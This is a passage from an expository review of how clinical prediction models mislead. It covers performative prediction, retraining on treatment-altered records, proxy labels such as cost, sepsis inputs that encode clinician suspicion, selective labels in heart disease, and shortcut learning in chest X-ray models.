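The opposite error is to abandon a useful model because acting on its predictions has lowered its measured accuracy. Suppose that nobody in the invented hospital had been treated, and that 60 of 100 carriers and 20 of 100 others died. Doctors then start giving carriers a new drug, and only 30 of the next 100 carriers die. The marker's sensitivity falls to 60% (30 of 50 deaths) and its specificity to 53% (80 of 150 survivors), so the AUROC drops from 0.71 to 0.57. If the drug had reduced the carriers' deaths to 20, the AUROC would have been 0.50, no better than guessing. A committee that judged the model by its AUROC might well switch it off, and deaths among carriers would rise again.

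Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it changes what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted, staff may take steps that keep her at home, and the prediction then looks wrong. Doctors may also withdraw life support because a model predicts death, which makes the prediction come true.

In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simple setting, doctors change the treatment of only one of the two groups, so the change in AUROC reveals whether that group gained or lost:

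| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Low-risk patients | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

They offer this method as a way for a hospital to find out afterwards whether a model it never properly tested did harm, but advise against relying on the method for new models. The method gives the wrong answer if anything else changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the quality of nursing.

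### Why stable calibration can be a bad sign

Checking calibration would catch the problem that the AUROC misses in the first example, because the model predicts a 60% risk of death for carriers and 80% of them die. But the model is also miscalibrated in the second example, where it predicts a 60% risk and only 30% die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for every group of patients, either doctors did not change the treatment or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

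This conclusion is a little too strong, because the theorem considers only the outcome that the model predicts. If a hospital stopped giving radiotherapy to patients whose survival it did not affect, the survival model would stay calibrated, and those patients would avoid the side effects. Still, the theorem undermines the common assumption that a model must be working as intended if its predictions remain accurate after deployment.

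The direction of the error is more informative than its size. More deaths than predicted suggest harm, and fewer suggest benefit. But this method compares outcomes before and after deployment, so other changes in care can distort the result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to only some caregivers, chosen at random.

### Retraining on records that the model has changed

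When a model's accuracy falls, the usual response is to retrain it on recent patients. In the example of the successful drug, the retrained model would learn that carriers have a 30% risk of death. Doctors who treat only patients with a risk of 40% or more would then stop treating carriers, and the death rate among carriers would return to 60 in 100. In the example of the withheld treatment, the retrained model would give carriers an 80% risk and make treating them look even more futile.

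*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some of the cases. If researchers refit the score to these women's records without allowing for the aspirin, it will underestimate the risk for the women who need aspirin. Doctors may not even have recorded that they acted on the score.

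*Dissecting Performative Prediction (2026)*, a survey of the general theory, describes the patient population as a function of the model used on it. Each deployment changes the data, and each retraining fits the model to the changed data. Under some conditions, retraining eventually stops changing the model, which then correctly predicts the results of its own use. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that a stable model is not necessarily a good one. They imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and whose doctors treat in proportion to the model's risk score. The model could settle on a score of 30%, leading the doctors to give a mild treatment that leaves her risk at 30%. The prediction is correct, but she is worse off than if the model had reported her untreated risk of 50%.

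Retraining also makes it harder to choose between models. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley et al., 2020) constructs an example in which the first score only sorts patients into two groups, while its replacement has the same mathematical form as the true risk. The replacement is the better model but can appear worse, because it is fitted to data from patients whose care the first score had changed.

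### A simulation of models in intensive care

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) estimated the size of these effects using the records of about 130,000 intensive care patients from the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston and five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The study appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*.

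Vaid and colleagues trained their models on real records and then, instead of having clinicians use them, changed some of the later outcomes to imitate successful use. If a model correctly predicted that a patient would die, the simulation might relabel her as a survivor, which they call a label inversion. The share of correct warnings that prevented the outcome ranged from 5% to 75%. To represent staff neglecting patients whom the model had correctly marked as safe, they also relabeled 1% of those patients as having died. They set every cut-off so that the model caught 90% of cases, so any loss of accuracy appears as extra false alerts.

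The first simulation divided the Boston records into ten periods and retrained a model that predicted death in intensive care after each one. When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. This drop in specificity would increase the number of false alerts per 1,000 survivors from 560 to 730. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Performance leveled off after two or three retrainings.

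The drop in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 comes from a single period in which the model was already weak. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of warnings succeeded, and to 0.41 when 50% did. A tenfold increase in successful warnings therefore increased the loss by only about half. The allowance for neglect was the same at every success rate and may account for part of the loss at the lowest rate, although Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired the model even with little or no neglect. They also left the altered outcomes in place when they measured performance, so some of the loss may be harmless, arising only because patients saved by an alert count as false alarms.

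In the second simulation, using a model to predict acute kidney injury made the data worse for training a later model to predict death. Kidney injury often precedes death in intensive care, so preventing the injury can also prevent the death. The New York records for training the mortality model included 1,074 deaths, of which 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. The simulation changed 18 of those deaths to survivals when 5% of the kidney injury warnings were effective, and 185 when half were. The training data then included patients who looked close to death but survived, with nothing in the records to explain why. The mortality model's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.86 to no lower than 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when 5% of the warnings were effective and to 0.54 when half were.

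The third simulation ran both models at once. When staff acted on one model's warning, the patient's condition changed, and the simulation counted the other model's score as invalid. If staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, this invalidated 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions. At 75%, it invalidated 5,841 kidney predictions and 6,962 mortality predictions. The share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. These figures are probably too pessimistic for a model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes, since a new score soon replaces the old one. They suit an outpatient clinic better, where a score may guide treatment until the next visit months later.

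ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the ranges from the published version. Specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining and by 8% to 15% in the new mortality model, and two models running together reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These are estimates of what could happen under stated assumptions, and only monitoring models in use can show how far they drift.

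Diagnostic models are less exposed, because later treatment cannot change whether a patient had a disease at the time of the scan. Vaid and colleagues note that diagnostic models can still distort the data for other models. If a scan-reading model moves the sickest patients to the front of the queue, severe disease will lead to death less often than it did in the old records.

### Remedies and what they cost

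#### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

A developer can train a model to estimate a patient's risk without treatment, or the risk under each of several treatments. Testing such a model is difficult because nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a way to test models of the kind used with statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. Researchers estimate when each treated patient would have had the event if she had never taken the drug, then check the predictions against these estimated times in the usual way. The test results will be wrong if the researchers misjudge how well statins work.

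The main drawback of these methods is the data they need. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that the methods require either large randomised trials with detailed patient information, or records that include every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Hospital records seldom include everything a doctor noticed at the bedside. The records also have to contain patients who received each treatment. In the invented hospital, every carrier had been treated, so no method could have used the records alone to predict that 80% of untreated carriers would die.

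#### Recording which predictions staff acted on

Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking how and when predictions influence care, so that developers know which outcomes a model may have altered. In a Mount Sinai press release, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid also calls for government guidelines. Hospitals whose software cannot track this influence would have to stop using their models until they installed software that can.

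Knowing which patients received an intervention does not fully solve the problem. When Vaid and colleagues added this information to the retrained model's inputs, the model relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. Removing those patients from the data leaves fewer examples of an outcome that is often already rare. Neither method restored the specificity lost after retraining. In the simulation with two linked conditions, the methods helped to varying degrees when few warnings succeeded and made no noticeable difference when many did.

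#### Withholding the score or the treatment at random

When an intervention is assigned at random, the patients who don't receive it show what happens without it. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) used a trial of this kind at the University of Michigan's hospital. Staff already telephoned some patients after discharge to prevent readmissions, and the hospital wanted to know whether Epic's readmission model was better than the score it already used, the LACE index. Stopping all the calls would have given data unaffected by them but left the team that made them without work. Instead, the trial randomly assigned 1,518 patients to receive a call or not.

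The simplest analysis uses only the patients who received no call. With that method, the trial would have needed more than 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting Epic's modest advantage. Including everyone without correction would have reduced the number to about 500, but it lowers a model's score for correctly identifying patients whom a call then keeps out of hospital. Chen and colleagues reweight the called patients to resemble a group that nobody had called. They do this twice, first by estimating each patient's risk of readmission without a call and then by estimating the effect of the call, and average the results. This method would have needed about 200 patients. It depends on those estimates being good, and it still requires a trial in which some patients receive no call.

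Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a permanent version, in which a randomly chosen "holdout" group receives ordinary care without the score, and developers retrain the model only on that group. Patients who received a score and happened to go untreated can't replace the holdout group, because the score helped decide who went untreated. Women in a pre-eclampsia holdout group would face a higher risk, since their doctors would be less able to tell who needs aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives are worse, because an outdated or badly retrained score gives every patient a less accurate prediction, while a holdout limits the harm to a few. Under their assumptions, the total harm grows with the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large has about four times the harm. The argument works best for a large health system and depends on the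 score being useful.

A hospital unwilling to randomise can compare patients just above the cut-off with those just below it, who have almost the same risk but receive different care. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) extends this method to models and cut-offs that change during the study. A patient with a 12% risk might receive treatment while the cut-off is 10%, and a similar patient might not receive it after the cut-off rises to 15%. In the paper's simulations, 3,000 patients were enough for stable results. The method measures the effect of being assigned to treatment, whether or not the patient receives it, and is least informative about patients far from the cut-off.

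### Models that recommend treatment

Some research models recommend a treatment instead of giving a risk score. For sepsis, they suggest doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which action in each situation leads to the best eventual result. The program cannot experiment on patients, so it learns from records of what doctors did.

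Researchers also use old records to estimate how patients would have fared under the program's advice. One method gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to make the choices the program recommends. Such patients become scarce as the number of decisions grows. If doctors agree with the program half the time, only about one patient in 1,000 will have received the recommended treatment at ten decisions in a row. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* warns that this kind of evaluation can fail badly when a model recommends treatments that the records do not cover. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) also points out that different groups use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

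*Off by a beat*, a paper by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo in *npj Digital Medicine*, examines a flaw in sepsis treatment models called temporal misalignment. The flaw arises when the training data match a treatment with the patient's condition at the wrong time.

This problem can arise when developers summarise a hospital stay in fixed blocks, usually of four hours. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low at 8:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 8:30, and the pressure is normal from 9:00 until noon. The summary for that block combines a nearly normal average blood pressure with a dose of vasopressor. A program that treats the average as what the doctor saw will learn that doctors give the drug to patients who hardly need it. It will also miss much of the drug's benefit, because the recovery appears in the data as the patient's starting condition. In actual use, the program would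 have only the measurements taken before the decision.

Dividing records into fixed blocks of time can cause problems even when the order of events is right. In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained programs on data with either natural or regular time intervals, then tested them in a simple navigation task and a diabetes simulator. Programs trained on regular intervals performed considerably worse in live use. They suggest that forcing data into regular intervals creates sequences of events that never happened, distorts what the program learns about how soon things change, and lets small errors build up. Standard evaluation on old records could miss the problem. The published version, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reports that such evaluation cannot detect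 it at all if the test data have been divided in the same way, so a hospital might start a clinical trial too early. The patients were simulated and had diabetes rather than sepsis, but the problem comes from how the data are prepared.

Shorter time blocks may help. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compared several lengths and found that blocks of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but the comparison relied on old records, and the pattern depended on how the program was trained. Shorter blocks also mean more decisions per patient, which can leave fewer patients whose whole treatment matches the program's advice.

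Another way to find faults is to change one measurement and see how the recommendation changes. Ren and Liao did this with MedDT, a sepsis treatment model, by raising the patient's lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The model then recommended a lower dose of vasopressor, contrary to resuscitation guidelines. A model could learn this from the records of dying patients, whose doctors stop the drugs while lactate is still rising.

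## Audits of what the records really measure

Ren and Liao noticed MedDT's odd advice about lactate by probing the finished model. Researchers can also look for the source of such faults by comparing the training records with other evidence about the same patients, such as laboratory results, the times of doctors' orders or a manual reading of the notes. Such an audit can explain why a model goes wrong, but it cannot show that the error harmed anyone, because the auditors never see how the same patients would have fared with a better model or with none.

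Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared a simple automated search of hospital records with a reliable reference standard for the same pneumonia study. The search came close to the reference standard, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured death rate. Some of those patients did not belong in the study, and others had inaccurate records. Narrowing the group of patients improved the result, although a much narrower group might have its own biases, which would be hard to estimate.

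### A label that stands for something else

American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use software to choose the candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of insurance claims to score each patient's expected needs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked the family doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

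The model was trained to predict patients' medical spending in the next year. Sicker patients usually cost more, but spending also depends on whether they can get care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty with transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if, like this one, it does not use race as an input.

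The audit compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

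An ordinary calibration check would have missed the problem. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the model predicted its label, cost, about equally well for both. Validation compares predictions with the label but does not test whether the label is the right one to predict.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested a remedy by training three new models on the same kind of data and changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

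| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and the models perform similarly on most measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training method, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

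Doctors had the chance to correct the scores but did little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, a difference small enough to be chance, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band had been picked. The audit did not follow the patients who missed out, and how much they lost depends on how well the program works.

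A label can also identify the right disease at the wrong time. Many sepsis models learn to predict when a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 definition. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written summaries of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). In Dutta and colleagues' silent trial, the median warning was 3.4 hours. If the same 7-hour gap applied in that trial, a typical correct alert would come more than three hours after a clinician would have started treatment.

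All eight patients in the survey had sepsis, so the answers do not show how many patients without it the same clinicians would have treated just as early. Weissman and colleagues recommend training models on outcomes that match decisions at the bedside. This is difficult because researchers already struggle to agree on who had sepsis, and the definition they choose changes a model's measured performance. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* (2025) describes labeling sepsis in retrospect as inherently difficult and identifies this as a cause of results that other teams cannot easily replicate.

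### Inputs that record a clinician's suspicion

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotic orders as an input, so Kamran and colleagues measured how much of its accuracy depended on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. They used the model's stored scores from 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They counted the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

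The analysis used the hospital's own cut-off of 6 and counted scores up to three different points in the stay:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the clinician's first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% among all patients, so an alert at that stage did little to help the clinician identify sepsis. Blood cultures made the most difference of the four orders. The AUROC was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the culture order, and 0.61 when they did the same for fluids. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the data "encodes, perhaps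 unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 came from having less data, because stopping at the first order left a median of 22 orders in the record instead of 79. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, 0.09 of the Epic model's loss of 0.15 came from predicting earlier with less data, and 0.06 from its reliance on orders.

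The scoring method may explain why the result was slightly worse than guessing. Kamran and colleagues judged each stay by its highest score in the period. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. If nobody placed any of the four orders for a patient without sepsis, that patient therefore had far more chances to reach a high score.

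Version 2 does much better on this test. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and moved the deadline for a correct prediction earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, from a range of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems to a range of 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases that the model caught, the median warning before that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Version 1 did worse than version 2 on the same patients. Epic had changed the algorithm and the label, and each health system had retrained the model on its own patients, so it is unclear from this comparison which change helped most.

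Version 2 was sending alerts during the study. An alert could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 label, and so make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They think the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1.

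#### When and how often staff take measurements

The same problem can arise even when the inputs don't include antibiotics or cultures, because the timing of a laboratory test often predicts survival better than its result does. Agniel, Kohane and Weber reported this in 2018 in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*.

In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models on 7,762 intensive care patients from one hospital to predict death from the first 48 hours of data. The simplest models used mainly the latest measurements, a second group added trends, and a third added how often and when staff had taken the measurements. Such measurement patterns may not carry over to a hospital where staff have different habits.

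| AUROC | Latest values | With trends | With trends and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, 21,682 later patients | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| 204 other hospitals, 43,878 patients | 0.790 | 0.819 | 0.818 |

Trends in the patient's condition were useful everywhere. Information on timing gave a small gain at the original hospital but no clear benefit at the others, improving predictions at only 48% of them.

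Training on many hospitals may solve part of the problem. When Pike trained models on the multi-hospital data, timing helped even in hospitals that had contributed no training patients, and it still helped after he cut the training set to 7,762 patients. But when he deleted three-quarters of the measurements to imitate a unit that monitors patients less often, the models with timing did worse than those without it. Retraining on equally sparse records restored their advantage but made them less accurate on complete records, so a hospital that changes its monitoring routine may need to retrain such a model.

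Filling in missing values does not remove these clues. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists, among its sources of bias, tests ordered because staff suspected a problem. The model's developers acknowledge that it can still partly detect which tests staff took.

#### Is a doctor's suspicion fair evidence?

A developer could reply that clinicians are often right. A doctor who orders a lactate test has usually seen something worrying, so excluding the order from the model would discard good evidence. Whether this reply is convincing depends on how the hospital plans to use the score.

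A forecast that relies on doctors' orders can still be useful for planning a hospital's workload. A manager deciding how many intensive care beds to staff tomorrow only needs the forecast to be accurate. Spending is also a sensible label when an insurer is setting next year's budget. The product that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs well, and the bias arose because health systems used its predictions to decide who needed care.

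The reply fails for early warning, where the purpose is to alert a clinician to a patient she is not yet worried about. If the score rises because she has just ordered a blood culture, the alert takes up her time and gives her no new information. It could still be useful to somebody else, such as a rapid response team that has not seen the patient, but a hospital could achieve the same by notifying the team of the order. Trusting the score can also be dangerous. A doctor reassured by a low score may order fewer tests, and if the model treats few tests as a sign of health, the score will then stay low.

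For an early-warning model, the test that Kamran and colleagues used is therefore more relevant than accuracy over the whole stay. But the test is limited because an order is only a proxy for suspicion. A doctor may worry for an hour before ordering anything, or may order a lactate test routinely.

### Treatment that hides the risk

A model may learn to rate high-risk patients as low-risk if intensive treatment has improved their outcomes. The best-known example comes from Caruana and colleagues' 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers had trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where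 the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients.

Suppose 15% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die with ordinary care and 8% with intensive care, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die. If the asthma patients all received intensive care, the records contain only the 8% and the 11%. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would choose asthma patients first, and so take away the intensive care that had made them look safe. The model would still have been accurate on the old records, as with the self-fulfilling prophecies that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe.

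The pneumonia researchers decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. To address this problem, Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up separate contributions from each input and from a few pairs of inputs, and shows each contribution as a graph. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk can remove that contribution or redraw its graph.

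This works only for mistakes that a doctor recognises. Asthma is an easy case because chest physicians know it is dangerous, but a misleading pattern in an unfamiliar blood marker could look like a discovery. Also, once the asthma term is deleted, the model scores asthma patients like everyone else. In the invented example, it would give them a risk of about 11%, still below the 15% they would face with ordinary care. Other inputs, such as a prescription for an inhaler, could bring part of the error back.

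Sepsis labels may hide risk in a similar way. If a doctor gives antibiotics early and the patient's organs never fail, the patient does not meet the definition and enters the training data as someone without sepsis. Auditors can sometimes check for this distortion. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues ran several tests to rule out that the care program had improved the health measures they used to judge the scores.

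### Outcomes known only for the patients someone tested

Some diagnoses require an invasive test, and doctors perform it only on patients they suspect of having the disease, so everyone else has no label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can cause more serious problems than gaps in the data.

Suppose a hospital sees 2,000 people with possible heart disease, 1,000 with a normal ECG and 1,000 with an abnormal one. One form of the disease shows up on the ECG and affects 100 of the patients with abnormal ECGs. Another form does not show up on the ECG but causes alarming symptoms, and it affects 50 patients in each group. Doctors test 90% of the patients with abnormal ECGs, whatever their symptoms. Among the patients with normal ECGs, they test 45 of the 50 who have the second form, because of their symptoms, and only 10% of the rest.

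| | Normal tracing | Abnormal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Disease among those tested | 45 of 140 (32%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| Disease among those not tested | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal tracing signals twice the risk of an abnormal one. That is true of those patients, but the model would be badly wrong about people nobody has thought to test, who most need a warning.

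Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this reversal in real data. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Doctors confirm it by passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Using data from an American emergency department, they trained three models on visits in which patients had this test. The models predicted from the tracing whether the patient would have a stent or bypass operation within ten days, with AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770.

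They then applied the models to 65,854 visits in which the patient had neither this procedure nor a stress test. These patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so the researchers compared the scores with major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days. The AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores were less likely to have one of these events.

That comparison changes both the patients and the outcome, and a cardiovascular event can happen for reasons other than a missed diagnosis. A second experiment avoids this problem by varying only the label. Schubert and colleagues trained models for particular forms of the disease on data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient had undergone the arterial examination. They then evaluated the models on the same Americans, who had not had the examination.

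| Label used in training | AUROC in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic change on the tracing (STEMI) | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that change (NSTEMI) | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |

Unstable angina can leave the ECG normal, and the model trained to predict it ranked patients' risk backwards. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiovascular event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. The label for any acute coronary syndrome combined useful signals with misleading ones and was almost useless. The NSTEMI result fits the theory less well, because NSTEMI can also occur with a normal ECG, yet the model trained to predict it worked nearly as well as the best two.

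Schubert and colleagues propose training on forms of the disease that the tracing can show, or adding symptoms and blood markers to the inputs. In a simulation, they also tried the standard statistical correction, which gives more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. The reversal remained when the weights depended only on the model's inputs, but disappeared when they used each patient's true chance of being tested, which hospitals rarely know. That chance also depended on clinical signs missing from the model's inputs.

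#### When selection does damage

Selective testing is not always harmful. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) analyses the related case where an input is missing for untested patients. If doctors choose whom to test using only information that the model already includes, tested and untested patients who match on that information have the same risk, however selective the doctors are. Their risks can differ when doctors also respond to signs of disease that the model leaves out.

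For example, the short version of an equation for predicting kidney failure uses age, sex and a blood-based estimate of kidney function, which most patients with kidney disease have on file. The longer version adds the level of the protein albumin in the urine, which doctors often measure only when they have a particular reason. A researcher might fill in the missing albumin values by assuming that untested patients resemble tested ones with the same age, sex and kidney function. Delord proves that this carries all of the selection bias into the completed data. He suggests checking whether symptoms outside the model help to predict who had the test, after allowing for the model's inputs, though this check can detect only reasons for testing that were recorded.

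#### Estimating errors in a new hospital

A hospital that wants to adopt a model trained elsewhere faces two problems at once. Its patients differ from those of the original hospital, and the original hospital knows the outcomes only of the patients it tested. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate the model's average error in the new hospital before anyone uses it there. Each tested patient from the original hospital receives a weight:

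weight = (frequency of such patients in the new hospital / frequency in the old one) × (1 / chance of being tested in the old one)

If a type of patient is twice as common in the new hospital and the old hospital tested half of its patients of that type, each tested patient counts four times. Weights like these can be unstable, so the method combines them with a second model that predicts the size of the error for each type of patient. This makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either the weights or the second model.

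Ulichney and Coston tried their method on American intensive care records, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. Their method gave the least biased estimates. Correcting only for the difference in patients made the model look worse than it was, and more so as testing became more selective. Correcting only for selective testing also gave misleading estimates.

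The researchers then used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctor ordered the test. For a blood marker of heart strain, correcting only for selective testing gave a much lower estimate of error at two of the three hospitals than the combined method did. A hospital relying on the lower estimate might adopt a model it would otherwise reject, though nobody can confirm which estimate is right without testing the untested patients.

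The method assumes that the recorded inputs account for everything that affects both the decision to test and the outcome. When Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded factor that affected both, every method they compared became more biased as that factor grew stronger. The assumption would also fail for the heart-tracing models, because doctors chose patients for the arterial examination partly on symptoms and blood markers that do not appear on a tracing. A hospital would have to record those symptoms and markers for both tested and untested patients before it could use the method with these models.

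## Stress tests of image and biomarker models

Researchers can experiment on a finished model as often as they like, whereas a hospital cannot go back and test patients it never tested. In a stress test, researchers deliberately change the set of patients or the inputs and measure how the predictions change, usually to find out whether the model relies on shortcuts.

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is a good example. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain into the chest, so many X-rays labeled as pneumothorax also show a drain, and a model can do well by detecting drains. Researchers can check for this in several ways:

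- They can run the model at another hospital, where drains may be less closely tied to the diagnosis.
- They can mask part of the picture. A model that still predicts pneumothorax with the lungs covered must be using something else.
- They can match patients on the suspected shortcut, for example by comparing only patients without drains.
- They can alter one feature, such as by adding a drain to an X-ray of a healthy chest, and leave the rest of the picture as it was.

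*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a pneumothorax model had an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. The lower figure matters more because patients with drains have already been diagnosed.

A stress test can show that a model has a weakness, but not how often the weakness harms patients. That depends on how often hospitals use the model in the conditions where it fails and whether doctors notice the errors.

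### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

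Even the figure of 0.931 was misleading. The same network had an AUROC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai pictures alone and 0.733 on the NIH pictures alone. The combined figure is higher because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the other pictures came from the NIH. Recognising the hospital is therefore enough to correctly rank most pairs of a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861.

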